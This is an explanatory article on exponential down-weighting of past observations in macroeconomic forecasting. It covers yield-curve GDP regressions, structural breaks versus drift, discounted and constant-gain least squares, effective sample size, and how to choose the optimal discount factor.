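# Exponential down-weighting of past observations in macroeconomic forecasting

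## Why changing coefficients make old data a problem for forecasters

Exponential down-weighting estimates a statistical relationship by giving recent observations more weight than old ones. An observation's weight shrinks by the same factor, the discount factor γ, with each period of its age. At γ = 0.95 in quarterly data, a five-year-old observation has a little over a third of the weight of the newest one. Macroeconomists use the method to forecast quantities such as output growth and inflation because the relationships they forecast with tend to change over the decades their data cover. When a relationship has changed, using old data makes the estimate steadier but pulls it towards a relationship that no longer holds.

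### The forecasting regression

The yield curve is the set of interest rates that a government pays on its debt, ordered by how long it borrows for. Its slope is the gap between a long rate and a short one, say the ten-year bond rate minus the three-month bill rate. Economists have long used the slope to forecast growth in gross domestic product (GDP), since recessions have often followed periods in which the gap was small or negative. The regression behind such a forecast is short:

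y_t = β_t x_t + ε_t

The target, y_t, is GDP growth in quarter t. The predictor, x_t, is the slope at the end of the previous quarter, so the forecaster already knows it. The coefficient, β_t, is the number of percentage points of growth associated with each percentage point of slope. The error, ε_t, covers everything else that affected growth in that quarter. In practice, the regression also has an intercept, the growth expected when the slope is zero. The intercept is the coefficient on a second predictor that always equals 1, and it can change like any other coefficient.

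A forecaster first estimates β from past quarters, usually by least squares, which picks the value that minimizes the sum of squared errors. The forecaster then multiplies the estimate by the newest slope to get the one-step forecast, which is for the next quarter. If the estimate is 0.5 and the slope is 2 percentage points, the slope adds 1 point to forecast growth.

Introductory textbooks write β without the subscript t, which treats the coefficient as constant. If it is constant, forecasters have no reason to discard old data, because a quarter from 1962 carries as much information about β as a quarter from last year, provided the errors were equally large in both. When β changes over time, the 1962 quarter is evidence about β in 1962, which may differ from the value needed for a forecast today.

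### What a forecast error consists of

Forecasters usually judge a method by its mean squared forecast error (MSFE), the average squared gap between forecast and outcome. It has three parts:

MSFE = error variance + bias² + estimation variance

The error variance is unavoidable, because even a forecaster who knew today's coefficient exactly could not predict next quarter's ε. Bias is the systematic part of the forecast error, and it arises when the estimate uses data from periods with a different coefficient. Estimation variance arises because the estimate depends partly on chance in any finite sample, and it falls as the sample grows. Including old data therefore reduces estimation variance but increases bias if the coefficient has changed.

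So reacting to a real change can make a forecast less accurate. Boot and Pick (2020), in *Does modeling a structural break improve forecast accuracy?*, start from the observation that under squared-error loss it is better to ignore small breaks. The size of this effect can be calculated with a formula from Pesaran, Pick and Pranovich (2013), in *Optimal Forecasts in the Presence of Structural Breaks*. The example here is the simplest regression, with only an intercept, so the only coefficient is average growth. There are 100 quarters of data, and average growth changed once, ten quarters ago. The table measures the size of the change in standard deviations of the regression error and divides squared-error losses by the error variance, so the unavoidable part is 1.

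| Size of change | Data used | Bias² | Estimation variance | MSFE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | all 100 quarters | 0.20 | 0.01 | 1.21 |
| 0.50 | last 10 quarters | 0 | 0.10 | 1.10 |
| 0.25 | all 100 quarters | 0.05 | 0.01 | 1.06 |
| 0.25 | last 10 quarters | 0 | 0.10 | 1.10 |

The forecaster should drop the old data after the larger change and keep them after the smaller one. The two choices are equally good when the change is one third of a standard deviation. That is also the standard error of the change estimated from these 100 quarters, so when the true change is close to this size, the forecaster can hardly tell from the data whether it is large enough to justify dropping the old observations.

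### Drift and breaks

Econometricians describe changing coefficients in two main ways. In the first, called a random walk or drift, the coefficient moves each quarter by a small random step from its previous value. The steps are independent, so they partly cancel, and the typical distance between an old coefficient and today's grows with the square root of the time between them. A coefficient from eight years ago is therefore typically about twice as far from today's as one from two years ago. Under drift, even recent data are slightly out of date, and data lose their relevance gradually as they age.

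In the second description, the coefficient stays constant for years and then jumps, which is called a break. All observations after the last break are equally good evidence about today's coefficient. If there has been only one break, all observations before it carry the same bias, whether they are eleven quarters old or forty.

There are economic reasons to expect both. The best known is Robert Lucas's (1976) argument that people's decisions depend on the policy they live under, so a change of policy alters the coefficients of any regression that summarises those decisions. For example, the central bank largely determines the short end of the yield curve, so a given slope can mean different things under a bank that tolerates inflation and one that fights it. *Testing for multiple change-points in macroeconometrics* (Boldea and Hall, 2025) reviews a large literature that documents such changes,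 including a flatter Phillips curve (the relationship between inflation and economic slack) and shifts in how central banks set interest rates in response to inflation and output.

Forecasters often cannot tell from the data which description is right. For example, economists agree that US output growth became much less volatile in the 1980s. But Stock (2004), in *Structural Stability and Models of the Business Cycle*, reports a debate over whether this was a sharp break in the mid-1980s or part of a longer trend. Pesaran and colleagues see merits in both descriptions and think the choice should depend on the data at hand.

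The accuracy of the yield-curve regression has varied widely over time. Stock compared four-quarter-ahead forecasts of US growth that used the slope with forecasts from an autoregression, a model that predicts growth only from its own past. The MSFE of the slope forecasts was 0.48 times that of the autoregression from 1971 to 1984, but 2.51 times from 1985 to 1999. A forecaster who had learned to trust the slope in the first period would have made much larger errors than the autoregression in the second. Econbrowser's *Structural Breaks in the Term Spread-GDP Growth Relationship* (2024) splits postwar data at estimated break dates. In a simple regression on the last segment, from 1984 to 2023, the adjusted R², roughly the share of the variation in growth that the regression accounts for, is only 0.04.

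### How common the problem is

The yield curve may not be a representative example. In the classic check, *Evidence on Structural Instability in Macroeconomic Time Series Relations*, Stock and Watson (1996) used each of 76 monthly US series to forecast each of the others, 5,700 pairs in all. The series include output, employment, orders, inventories, prices, interest rates and money. In the working-paper version, Stock and Watson (1994) used data from 1959 to 1993 and applied several tests of the null hypothesis that the coefficients are constant.

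Nyblom's test, which looks for random-walk drift, rejected constancy in over 70% of the 5,700 pairs, and in almost 60% after an adjustment for errors whose variance changes. The Quandt likelihood ratio test, which looks for a single break at an unknown date, rejected it in about 60%. Stock and Watson set both tests to reject in 10% of cases if every coefficient were constant. The pairs overlap, so their results are not independent, but chance alone does not explain the difference between 10% and 60%. The estimated break dates cluster around 1974–75 and 1980–81. Pairs involving the variables macroeconomists care most about, such as industrial production, consumer prices and the Treasury bill rate, were if anything less stable than the rest.

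The tests gave different results, though. When Stock and Watson regressed each series on its own past values alone, the break test rejected constant coefficients for half of the 76 series at the 5% level, while the drift test did so for only a fifth. Tests based on accumulated forecast errors seldom rejected constant coefficients.

The second half of their study is less favorable to discounting old data. Stock and Watson compared sixteen methods on forecasts from 1979 to 1993. In 57% of the pairs, the lowest MSFE came from a model whose coefficients they either never updated or re-estimated each month on all the data so far. Two-variable models with drifting coefficients had the lowest MSFE in 10%, usually by a small margin. Although instability was widespread, the methods designed for it mostly did not forecast better. However, their longest sample covered 35 years, and a forecaster who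 in 2026 keeps all the data since 1959 is averaging over nearly twice that span.

A newer test by Boot and Pick helps to explain the gap between the two halves. It checks whether a break is large enough for post-break data to forecast better than the full sample. They applied it to 130 monthly US series in successive ten-year stretches, forecasting each series from its own previous value and looking for a break in the intercept. A standard break test found a break in 21.9% of the stretches, and their own test in 10.2%. When they used six past values instead of one, the shares were 11.4% and 3.7%. These figures are lower than Stock and Watson's partly because ten years leave less room for change than 35, and because only the intercept could break. But both tests used the same data, and more than half of the breaks the standard test found were too small, or too far back, to justify forecasting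 from post-break data alone.

In her survey *Forecasting in the Presence of Instabilities*, Rossi (2021) describes instability as widespread in economic series, but argues that breaks in a model's parameters are neither necessary nor sufficient for its forecasting performance to change. For example, if a model uses the slope of the yield curve and that slope is near zero today, even a large change in its coefficient barely changes the forecast. Performance can also change while the coefficients stay the same, because the errors can become more volatile. Rossi therefore advises forecasters to track how well a model predicts over time rather than test its parameters for breaks. This is sound advice for judging a forecast, but it doesn't address which data to use in making one.

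### What a forecaster can do

There are four basic options.

- Keep all the data, with equal weights, and add each new quarter as it arrives. This is an expanding window.
- Keep a fixed number of recent quarters, say the last 40, and drop the oldest whenever a new one comes in. This is a rolling window.
- Estimate when the last break happened and drop everything before it.
- Keep everything, but let the weight of each observation fade with age.

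Of the four, the expanding window has the lowest estimation variance but does nothing to reduce bias. Relying on the break date would often work well if the date were known. But Eklund, Kapetanios and Price (2010), in *Forecasting in the presence of recent structural change*, point out that standard break tests assume there are no breaks in a stretch at the end of the sample, typically 5% to 15% of it. With forty years of quarterly data, that is two to six years, so the tests cannot yet find the most recent breaks, which matter most to a forecaster. Even for older breaks the estimated dates tend to be imprecise, and when Pesaran and colleagues forecast GDP growth from the yield curve, the methods that relied on such dates did poorly.

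A rolling window doesn't require a break date, but the forecaster must choose its length. In a 40-quarter window, an observation gets full weight until it is ten years old and no weight the quarter after. If coefficients drift, nothing particular happens at ten years to justify that sudden drop. Weights that decline gradually with age avoid it, but the forecaster still has to choose how fast they decline, which is much the same problem as choosing the window's length.

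Schemes in which weight only falls with age can also underweight useful data. Giraitis, Kapetanios and Price (2012), in *Adaptive forecasting in the presence of recent and ongoing structural change*, note that regimes, in monetary policy for instance, can come and go. If an old regime returns, data from its first spell may be more useful than data from last year, but by then they have almost no weight.

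### From sales figures to regressions

Fading weights came into forecasting from business. Pesaran and colleagues trace exponential smoothing to Charles Holt (1957) and Robert Brown (1959), who worked on sales forecasts. A firm with thousands of products needs a monthly forecast for each, at almost no cost. With exponential smoothing, it moves last month's forecast a fixed fraction of the way towards the actual figure. That fraction is one minus the discount factor, and econometricians call it the gain. The firm stores only one number per product, but that number reflects all past sales, with weights that fade by a constant factor per month.

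A smoothed sales figure estimates a level that changes over time, which in regression terms is an intercept with no other predictors. Macroeconomists applied the same exponential weights to regressions with predictors, a method called discounted least squares, so that the estimated coefficient on, say, the slope of the yield curve can change over time.

By around 2010, researchers were testing ways to discount old data on large sets of macroeconomic series. Eklund and colleagues at the Bank of England compared several on about 200 UK and US series. They concluded that these methods were preferable to watching for breaks and reacting to them, though as a default they favoured averaging forecasts over many estimation windows. Giraitis and colleagues used the data to choose the rate of discounting for 191 series and reported good results. Pesaran and colleagues included exponential weights in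 their yield-curve forecasts for nine industrial economies.

Other results were less favorable. Eklund and colleagues cite a large comparison by Todd Clark and Michael McCracken in which discounted least squares and fixed rolling windows consistently ranked among the worst methods. They also cite earlier work by Pesaran and Pick, who found that the accuracy of exponentially weighted forecasts depended heavily on the discount factor. That sensitivity may explain some of the disagreement.

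## How exponential weights enter a regression

Discounted least squares changes one thing in a regression such as the yield-curve forecast. It multiplies each squared error by γ raised to the power of the observation's age before adding them up, and picks the coefficient b that minimizes the total:

Σ γ^(T−t) (y_t − b x_t)²

Here T is the newest quarter in the sample, so an observation from quarter t has age T − t, and the newest one has age 0 and weight 1. Setting the derivative with respect to b to zero gives the estimate:

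b = Σ γ^(T−t) x_t y_t / Σ γ^(T−t) x_t²

With several predictors, x_t becomes a vector and a matrix inverse replaces the division. At γ = 1, the formula is ordinary least squares. Pesaran and colleagues write the estimator with an arbitrary weight for each observation, so it also covers rolling and expanding windows. Only the relative weights affect the estimate, because any common factor cancels between the numerator and the denominator.

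How much an observation counts depends on the size of x_t as well as on its age. The estimate is a weighted mean of the ratios y_t/x_t, with weight γ^(T−t) x_t² on each quarter. At γ = 0.95, if the yield curve's slope was 3 percentage points five years ago and is 1 point now, the quarter from five years ago counts about three times as much as the newest one.

### The forecast as a weighted mean

When the regression has only an intercept, x_t is always 1 and the forecast is a weighted mean of past values. The weights γ^age add up to (1−γ^T)/(1−γ), so each observation's share of the total is

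(1−γ) γ^age / (1−γ^T)

Suppose growth over the last five quarters was 4, 3, 3, 1 and 1 per cent, oldest first. The example uses γ = 0.8, lower than macroeconomists normally choose, so that the weights differ visibly within five quarters.

| Age | Growth (%) | γ^age | Share of weight | Share × growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 4 | 0.410 | 0.122 | 0.487 |
| 3 | 3 | 0.512 | 0.152 | 0.457 |
| 2 | 3 | 0.640 | 0.190 | 0.571 |
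| 1 | 1 | 0.800 | 0.238 | 0.238 |
| 0 | 1 | 1.000 | 0.297 | 0.297 |

The last column adds up to a forecast of 2.05%. Equal weights would give 2.4%.

In a long sample, γ^T is close to zero, so many texts drop the denominator and write the shares as (1−γ)γ^age. Pesaran and colleagues warn that this approximation can be poor when the sample is short and γ is close to 1. With 100 quarters and γ = 0.99, the simplified shares add up to only 0.63. If growth had been 2% in every quarter, the forecast would be 1.27%.

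### Updating one observation at a time

A forecaster doesn't need to rerun the regression every quarter. Call the denominator of the estimate R and the numerator C, so that b = C/R. When a new quarter arrives, every old observation becomes one period older, so both sums shrink by the factor γ and then gain one new term:

R_new = γ R_old + x²

C_new = γ C_old + x y

Since C_old equals R_old b_old, the term γ C_old equals (R_new − x²) b_old. Putting that into the second line and dividing by R_new gives

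b_new = b_old + (x / R_new) (y − x b_old)

The last bracketed term is the error of the forecast made with the old coefficient. The forecaster moves the coefficient in the direction that would have reduced this error. Only b and R have to be stored.

In the five-quarter example, the estimate after the first quarter is 4 and R is 1. In the second quarter R becomes 0.8 × 1 + 1 = 1.8, and the estimate becomes 4 + (3 − 4)/1.8 = 3.44. The next three estimates are 3.26, 2.50 and 2.05, the last of which matches the table. The fraction of the forecast error added to the estimate, 1/R, falls from 1 to 0.56, 0.41, 0.34 and 0.30. With more data it would level off at the gain, 1 − γ = 0.2. Under equal weights the fraction would be one divided by the number of observations and would keep falling towards zero, so after sixty years of data a new quarter would hardly move the estimate. Because discounting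 keeps the fraction from falling below 1 − γ, economists call the recursive form constant-gain least squares.

Agnew (1982), in *Econometric forecasting via discounted least squares*, derived updating formulas of this kind for regressions with arbitrary predictors, extending Brown's formulas for smoothing. Economists who study learning also commonly use constant-gain updating to model how people revise their expectations. Branch and Evans, in *A Simple Recursive Forecasting Model*, found that a constant-gain rule forecast well out of sample and, of the rules they compared, came closest to the forecasts in the US Survey of Professional Forecasters. The Federal Reserve working paper *Forecasting with an adaptive control algorithm* applies the recursion to a small model of the US economy and reports smaller out-of-sample errors than ordinary least squares.

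### Starting values

The recursion needs values of b and R before the first observation arrives. *SIFt-RLS* (2024) includes a proof that, with starting values b_0 and R_0, the recursion gives exactly the b that minimizes

γ^T R_0 (b − b_0)² + Σ γ^(T−t) (y_t − b x_t)²

The first term penalizes moving away from the starting estimate, and this penalty fades as the sample grows. *Draft of chapter on Recursive Least Squares Learning* describes recursive and weighted estimation as equivalent only in very long samples. The fading penalty accounts for the difference. If R_0 is close to zero, the two methods agree from the start.

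Some forecasters instead fix the gain at 1 − γ from the first quarter. In the intercept-only case, this amounts to setting R_0 = 1/(1−γ), and the starting estimate then has a share of γ^T in the forecast. For the five quarters above, that share is 0.33. Starting from 4% gives a forecast of 2.69%, and starting from zero gives 1.38%, while discounted least squares gives 2.05%. Starting from zero gives the same result as the simplified shares, and its forecast is too low for the same reason. The starting estimate matters more when discounting is slower. After 100 quarters, its share is a harmless 0.6% at γ = 0.95 but 37% at γ = 0.99.

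The recursion also has a Bayesian interpretation, given in *Hedging Memory Horizons for Non-Stationary Prediction via Online Aggregation* (2026). In each period, the variance of the coefficients is divided by γ, and then the new observation reduces it.

That variance can grow very large if a predictor stops moving. Engineers call this problem covariance windup, and *SIFt-RLS* was written to address it. Macroeconomic data can produce a mild version. US short-term interest rates stayed close to zero for about seven years after the end of 2008. In a regression with the Treasury bill rate as its only predictor, each new quarter in that period added almost nothing to R, while discounting at γ = 0.95 removed 5% of it. After 28 quarters, 24% of R was left. Once the rate moved again, a forecast error of a given size could shift the coefficient up to four times as much as before.

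### Half-life and effective sample size

A discount factor such as γ = 0.95 is easier to interpret as a half-life, the age at which an observation has half the weight of the newest one. Solving γ^h = 0.5 gives a half-life of h = ln 0.5 / ln γ.

The effective sample size is the number of equally weighted observations that would give a mean as precise as the weighted one. If the errors are independent and have equal variance, the variance of a weighted mean is the error variance times the sum of the observations' squared shares of the total weight. That sum is 1/N for N equally weighted observations, so the effective sample size is one divided by the sum of squared shares. *Online Bootstrap Inference for the Trend of Nonstationary Time Series* (2026) notes that this formula is often attributed to the statistician Leslie Kish. For exponential weights in a long sample, the squared shares add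 up to (1−γ)²/(1−γ²), so the effective sample size is (1+γ)/(1−γ).

| γ | Half-life in periods | In years, quarterly data | In years, monthly data | Effective sample size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 6.6 | 1.6 | 0.5 | 19 |
| 0.95 | 13.5 | 3.4 | 1.1 | 39 |
| 0.98 | 34.3 | 8.6 | 2.9 | 99 |
| 0.99 | 69.0 | 17.2 | 5.7 | 199 |

The same γ discounts the past three times as fast in monthly data as in quarterly data. At 0.95, the effective sample is almost ten years of quarterly data but only a little over three years of monthly data. To keep the same rate of discounting in calendar time, a forecaster who moves from quarterly to monthly data should take the cube root of γ, so that three months of discounting equal one quarter's. The monthly equivalent of 0.95 is 0.983, which gives an effective sample of 117 months, or 39 quarters.

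The long-sample formula overstates the effective sample size when the data are short relative to the half-life. The exact size is the long-sample figure multiplied by (1−γ^T)/(1+γ^T). With 100 quarters of data and γ = 0.99, the exact size is 92, while the long-sample formula gives 199, which is more than the number of observations. With the same data and γ = 0.95, the correction is negligible.

Collecting more history therefore also stops helping at some point. Pesaran and Pick (2010) point out in *Forecast Combination across Estimation Windows* that the estimation variance does not vanish however long the sample becomes. At γ = 0.95, it stays near 1/39 of the error variance whether the data begin in 1990 or 1947. Exponential weights can therefore improve on equal weights only by reducing bias, and the amount of discounting this justifies depends on how fast the coefficients change.

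In a regression with predictors, the effective sample size is only a rough guide to the precision of a coefficient, because it summarises the weights and precision also depends on how much the predictor varied in the quarters with most of the weight. *Online Bootstrap Inference for the Trend of Nonstationary Time Series* adds that the effective sample size is harder to interpret when the variance of the observations changes over time.

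### Compared with rolling and expanding windows

The effective sample size can be used to match a discount factor with a rolling window. A 39-quarter window has the same effective sample size as γ = 0.95 in a long sample. The average age of the data, weighted by each observation's share, is also the same, at 19 quarters. A discount factor and a window with equal effective sample sizes always have equal average ages, but they spread the weight differently. The table gives the shares for an intercept-only forecast from 100 quarters of data.

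| Method | Newest quarter | Newest 20 quarters | Oldest 50 quarters | Effective sample size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expanding window | 1.0% | 20% | 50% | 100 |
| γ = 0.99 | 1.6% | 29% | 38% | 92 |
| γ = 0.95 | 5.0% | 65% | 7% | 39 |
| Rolling window of 39 quarters | 2.6% | 51% | 0% | 39 |

At γ = 0.99 the weights are fairly close to those of an expanding window. At γ = 0.95 the newest quarter gets twice the weight it has in the matching rolling window, and the two methods weight a 13-quarter-old observation about equally. Older quarters inside the window get less weight under exponential weighting, and about 13% of the total weight goes to data that the window excludes.

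The two methods therefore respond differently to an unusual quarter. Suppose growth in one quarter is 30 percentage points below normal, roughly what a lockdown can do to an annualized figure. With the rolling window, that quarter lowers the forecast by 0.8 points for almost ten years. The forecast then jumps back up when the quarter leaves the window, even though nothing has happened in the economy. *Discounted Least Squares* (1997) describes such jumps in forecasts from a straight line fitted to the last N data points, and gives them as the reason for seeking a smoother method. With exponential weights at γ = 0.95, the forecast falls by 1.5 points at first, about twice as much as with the window, then recovers gradually, with 0.2 points of the fall remaining after 39 quarters.

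### Reading a discount factor in a paper

Notation varies, so readers need to check what each number multiplies before comparing discount factors from two papers. Many authors write λ for the discount factor, but *Online Distributional Regression* (2024) uses γ for the gain, so the weights are powers of 1 − γ. A γ of 0.05 therefore corresponds to a discount factor of 0.95.

Some authors discount the data rather than the squared errors, a difference that is easier to miss. Chudik, Pesaran and Sharifvaghefi (2023), in *Variable Selection in High Dimensional Linear Regressions with Parameter Instability*, multiply both the target and the predictors by λ^age before running least squares. This multiplies each observation's error by λ^age and its squared error by λ^(2·age), so their discount factor for squared errors is λ².

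| What the paper reports | Weight on a squared error | Value equivalent to γ = 0.95 |
|---|---|---|
| Discount or forgetting factor γ | γ^age | 0.95 |
| Gain g | (1−g)^age | 0.05 |
| Factor λ applied to the data | λ^(2·age) | 0.975 |

The difference is large in practice. A λ of 0.95 applied to the data is equivalent to γ = 0.9025, which gives a half-life of under seven quarters and an effective sample size of about 19.5 rather than 39. Chudik and colleagues use a "light" set of λ values from 0.975 to 1 and a "heavy" set from 0.95 to 1. Converted to γ, the lower end of the light set is about 0.95, the stronger of the two discount factors that Pesaran and Pick use in their examples. The two papers use different conventions even though Hashem Pesaran co-wrote both.

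Discounted least squares also requires multiplying the intercept's column of ones by λ^age, like any other predictor. If the column is left at 1, the regression implies that the intercept in the original units was larger by a factor of 1/λ for each period further back. For example, if growth was always 2% over 100 quarters and λ = 0.95, the regression with a scaled intercept correctly forecasts 2%. With an unscaled intercept, the estimate is the plain average of the discounted growth figures, and the forecast is 0.4%.

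Chudik and colleagues define their down-weighted data as the target and the candidate predictors. The definition does not mention the intercept, which belongs to a separate group of variables that they always include, so anyone replicating their forecasts would need to check in the code whether the column of ones is also down-weighted. It is simpler to leave the data unweighted and give the weights γ^age to a weighted least-squares routine, provided the routine applies them to squared errors. If it multiplies the data by the weights instead, the weights must be the square roots of γ^age.

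## Bias against variance when coefficients drift steadily

The right amount of discounting depends on how fast the coefficient changes compared with how noisy the data are. If the coefficient follows a random walk, the best discount factor can be worked out exactly in the simplest case, a regression with only an intercept:

y_t = μ_t + ε_t

μ_t = μ_{t−1} + v_t

For GDP growth, μ_t is the average growth rate in quarter t, ε_t is the rest of that quarter's growth, and v_t is the change in the average since the previous quarter. The ε_t and v_t terms are independent and have mean zero. The drift-to-noise ratio, δ, is the standard deviation of v_t divided by that of ε_t. If ε_t has a standard deviation of 3 percentage points of annualized growth, δ = 0.1 means that the average typically moves by 0.3 points per quarter and by about 1.9 points over ten years.

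### Noise and staleness

In a long sample, the exponentially weighted forecast for the next quarter is

(1−γ) (y_T + γ y_{T−1} + γ² y_{T−2} + …)

It misses the outcome for three reasons. One is next quarter's error, which contributes 1 when all variances are divided by the error variance.

Another is the estimation noise from past errors, which equals one divided by the effective sample size, or (1−γ)/(1+γ).

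The third reason is that the data are out of date. The forecast misses the whole of the step that the average takes between now and next quarter. Only the newest observation reflects the step before that one, and it has a share of 1−γ in the forecast, so the forecast misses a fraction γ of that step. It misses γ² of the step before, and so on. Each step has variance δ², so the total is δ²(1 + γ² + γ⁴ + …) = δ²/(1−γ²). This part can be called staleness. Adding the three gives

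MSFE = 1 + (1−γ)/(1+γ) + δ²/(1−γ²)

Staleness is the bias from old data, and it appears in the formula as a variance. For any particular path of the average, old observations pull the forecast away from the current value by a definite amount. Because the steps are as likely to go up as down, these biases average to zero over all possible paths, so a variance measures their typical size.

### The best discount factor

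Raising γ reduces noise and increases staleness. Setting the derivative of the MSFE to zero gives (1−γ)² = γδ², or

δ = (1−γ)/√γ

When drift is slow, √γ is close to 1, so the best gain is only slightly smaller than δ. For example, if the average moves by 5% of an error's standard deviation per quarter, the best gain is just under 5%. Substituting the condition for the best gain into the MSFE formula gives a minimum of exactly 1/γ. At that minimum, staleness equals the noise divided by γ, so the two are nearly equal.

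The table shows the calculation for δ = 0.1. The last column uses the exact shares for a sample of 100 quarters.

| γ | Noise, long sample | Staleness, long sample | MSFE, long sample | MSFE, 100 quarters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 0.111 | 0.028 | 1.139 | 1.139 |
| 0.905 (best) | 0.050 | 0.055 | 1.105 | 1.105 |
| 0.95 | 0.026 | 0.103 | 1.128 | 1.127 |
| 0.99 | 0.005 | 0.503 | 1.508 | 1.272 |
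| 1 (equal weights) | 0 | no limit | no limit | 1.348 |

Equal weights do badly here because an average over 100 quarters is mostly an average of old growth rates. The noise is only 0.01, but the staleness is δ²(T+1)(2T+1)/(6T), or 0.338. Another 100 quarters of older data would raise the MSFE to 1.68. Even γ = 0.5, which halves an observation's weight every quarter and leaves an effective sample of three, gives an MSFE of 1.347, about the same as equal weights on 100 quarters.

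A rolling window of the right length can recover most of the loss. For δ = 0.1, the best length is 17 quarters, which gives an MSFE of 1.121. The excess over 1 is about 15% larger than with the best exponential weights.

In this example, discounting too little raises the MSFE more than discounting too much. Lowering γ by 0.085 from its best value, to 0.82, adds 0.02 to the MSFE. Raising it by the same amount, to 0.99, adds 0.40 in a long sample and 0.17 with 100 quarters. The effects differ because equal changes in γ change the gain by different proportions. The gain is about twice its best value at 0.82 and about a tenth of it at 0.99. Halving the gain and doubling it each raise the part of the MSFE above 1 by roughly a quarter.

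Still, forecasters usually think in terms of the discount factor, γ. Someone unsure whether the right value is nearer 0.90 or 0.99 has reason to lean towards the lower one. *A Causal Framework for Evaluating Jointly Longitudinal Outcomes and Surrogate Markers* (2026), a statistics paper from outside macroeconomics, recommends setting the discount factor slightly below the value that prior studies imply, to make the model more flexible.

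### Why the weights should be exponential

The calculation so far assumes exponential weights and finds the best γ. Pesaran and colleagues drop that assumption and minimize the MSFE over all sets of weights that add up to one. With no drift, the best weights are equal. As δ grows without limit, all the weight goes to the newest observation. Between these extremes, a matrix formula gives the exact weights, which are approximately exponential in large samples, provided γ is not too close to 1.

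An older argument, which they also present, shows where the exponential pattern comes from. The change in y from one quarter to the next is v_t + ε_t − ε_{t−1}. Two neighbouring changes share one error, with opposite signs, so their correlation is −1/(2+δ²). Changes further apart are uncorrelated. A first-order moving average has the same pattern:

y_t − y_{t−1} = ξ_t − γ ξ_{t−1}

Here ξ_t is the surprise in quarter t, the part of y_t that a forecaster could not have predicted from earlier data. In this model, neighbouring changes have a correlation of −γ/(1+γ²). Setting the two correlations equal gives δ = (1−γ)/√γ again.

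The forecast for the next quarter is y_T − γξ_T, where the surprise ξ_T is a combination of past values of y. Substituting that combination produces the exponential weights. Matching the covariances shows that the surprise has variance 1/γ, which equals the minimum MSFE found above, so no other weighting of a long history can achieve a lower MSFE.

Economists used exponential weights before they had this justification. McCulloch (2005), in *The Kalman Foundations of Adaptive Least Squares, With Application to U.S. Inflation*, recounts that Phillip Cagan's 1956 model of inflation expectations treated the gain as a subjective constant, to be inferred from people's behaviour. In 1960, John Muth and Rudolf Kalman independently showed that exponential weights give the best long-run forecast of a drifting average observed with noise, provided the gain has the value that δ implies, which depends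 on the series rather than on the forecaster.

### Short samples

Kalman's solution also covers short samples, and it shows how much the large-sample condition matters. Let N_t be one divided by the best gain after t observations. McCulloch gives the rule for updating it, which in the notation used above is

N_t = 1 + 1/(1/N_{t−1} + δ²), with N_1 = 1

Without drift, N_t is the number of observations. With δ = 0.1, it levels off at 10.5, which gives a gain of 0.095 and γ = 0.905. McCulloch calls N_t the effective sample size, but its limit is only about half of (1+γ)/(1−γ), so the two measures are not directly comparable.

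The best gain is 0.126 after ten quarters and 0.099 after twenty. Discounted least squares with γ = 0.905 has gains of 0.151 and 0.110, so it discounts a little too fast at first. This barely raises the MSFE, which is 1.139 after ten quarters, compared with 1.137 for the best possible weights.

If γ is close to 1, the approximation takes longer to become accurate, but there is less to gain from discounting. Pesaran and colleagues simulated drifting averages 10,000 times for each combination of drift and sample size. The table gives the MSFE of the best weights, calculated with the true δ, relative to that of equal weights. Values below 1 are improvements.

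| Best γ | δ | 50 observations | 100 observations | 200 observations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 0.224 | 0.64 | 0.46 | 0.29 |
| 0.90 | 0.105 | 0.91 | 0.78 | 0.62 |
| 0.95 | 0.051 | 0.99 | 0.95 | 0.88 |
| 0.98 | 0.020 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.98 |

The benefit grows with the sample because equal weighting gets worse as old data accumulate. At γ = 0.95, with 25 years of quarterly data, the improvement is only about 5%, even for a forecaster who knows δ. Forecasters have to estimate δ, and in the same simulations this cut the improvement to under 3%. At γ = 0.98, estimating δ turned a negligible gain into a loss of about 1%.

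Drift this slow may well be typical. In the working-paper version, Pesaran and colleagues note that the commonly used discount factors, from 0.95 to 0.99, make sense only if coefficients change very little per period compared with the errors. With an error of 3 percentage points, γ = 0.95 implies that average growth typically moves by about 0.15 points per quarter, or 1 point over ten years. For monthly US inflation from 1913 to 2005, McCulloch estimated a long-run gain of 0.0078, equivalent to a quarterly γ of about 0.977. Coefficients can therefore drift enough for a test to detect it in a long sample, even when discounting would improve forecasts only a little. This may partly explain the gap between Stock and Watson's test results and their forecast comparison.

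### Several predictors

A regression with several predictors has more coefficients to estimate, and each adds noise. Drift in a coefficient also matters more if its predictor takes large values. We can measure drift for the regression as a whole by D, which is the variance of each coefficient's step times the average square of its predictor, summed over the coefficients and divided by the error variance. If the steps of different coefficients are correlated, D also includes terms for their covariances. With an intercept alone, D is δ².

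With k coefficients and a long sample, the MSFE is approximately

1 + k(1−γ)/(1+γ) + D/(1−γ²)

Minimizing this gives

(1−γ)²/γ = D/k

The best discount factor γ therefore depends on the average drift per coefficient. At this γ, the MSFE exceeds 1 by k(1−γ)/γ, or roughly √(kD) when drift is slow.

The yield-curve regression has an intercept and a slope coefficient. Suppose only the slope coefficient drifts, in steps of 0.15 per quarter, and the yield-curve slope is typically about 2 percentage points. Each step then moves the forecast by about 0.3 points, a tenth of a 3-point error, so D is 0.01. With k = 2, the best γ is about 0.93, compared with 0.905 if the intercept were known. Steps this large are probably unrealistic, because the coefficient would typically move by almost 1 over ten years.

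Engineers derived a similar rule for adaptive filters, which use the same recursion to track changing signals. Schniter (2001), in *A Derivation of the Steady-State MSE of RLS*, obtained a best gain of approximately √(D/k), which differs from the rule above only by the factor √γ. The derivation also includes a more accurate formula for the part of the MSFE above 1:

(k(1−γ) + D/(1−γ)) / (2 − k(1−γ))

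For k = 1, this is identical to the result for a drifting average. For larger k, the denominator shows that the simpler approximation works only when k(1−γ) is much smaller than 2. A regression with 20 coefficients and γ = 0.95 has k(1−γ) = 1, so the error is about twice the approximate value. The effective sample of 39 quarters is small for 20 coefficients, so discounting gives a large regression a large estimation error even if every predictor is useful.

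### One discount factor for all coefficients

The rule averages drift over all coefficients, even if only one of them drifts. Suppose a regression has four coefficients and uncorrelated predictors, one coefficient drifts, and D is 0.01. Then D/k is 0.0025, and the best common γ is about 0.95. But the best γ for the drifting coefficient alone would be 0.905, and for the three constant ones it would be 1.

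| Discounting | Noise | Staleness | MSFE |
|---|---|---|---|
| γ = 0.905 for all four | 0.200 | 0.055 | 1.255 |
| γ = 0.951 for all four | 0.100 | 0.105 | 1.205 |
| γ = 0.905 for the drifting one only | 0.050 | 0.055 | 1.105 |

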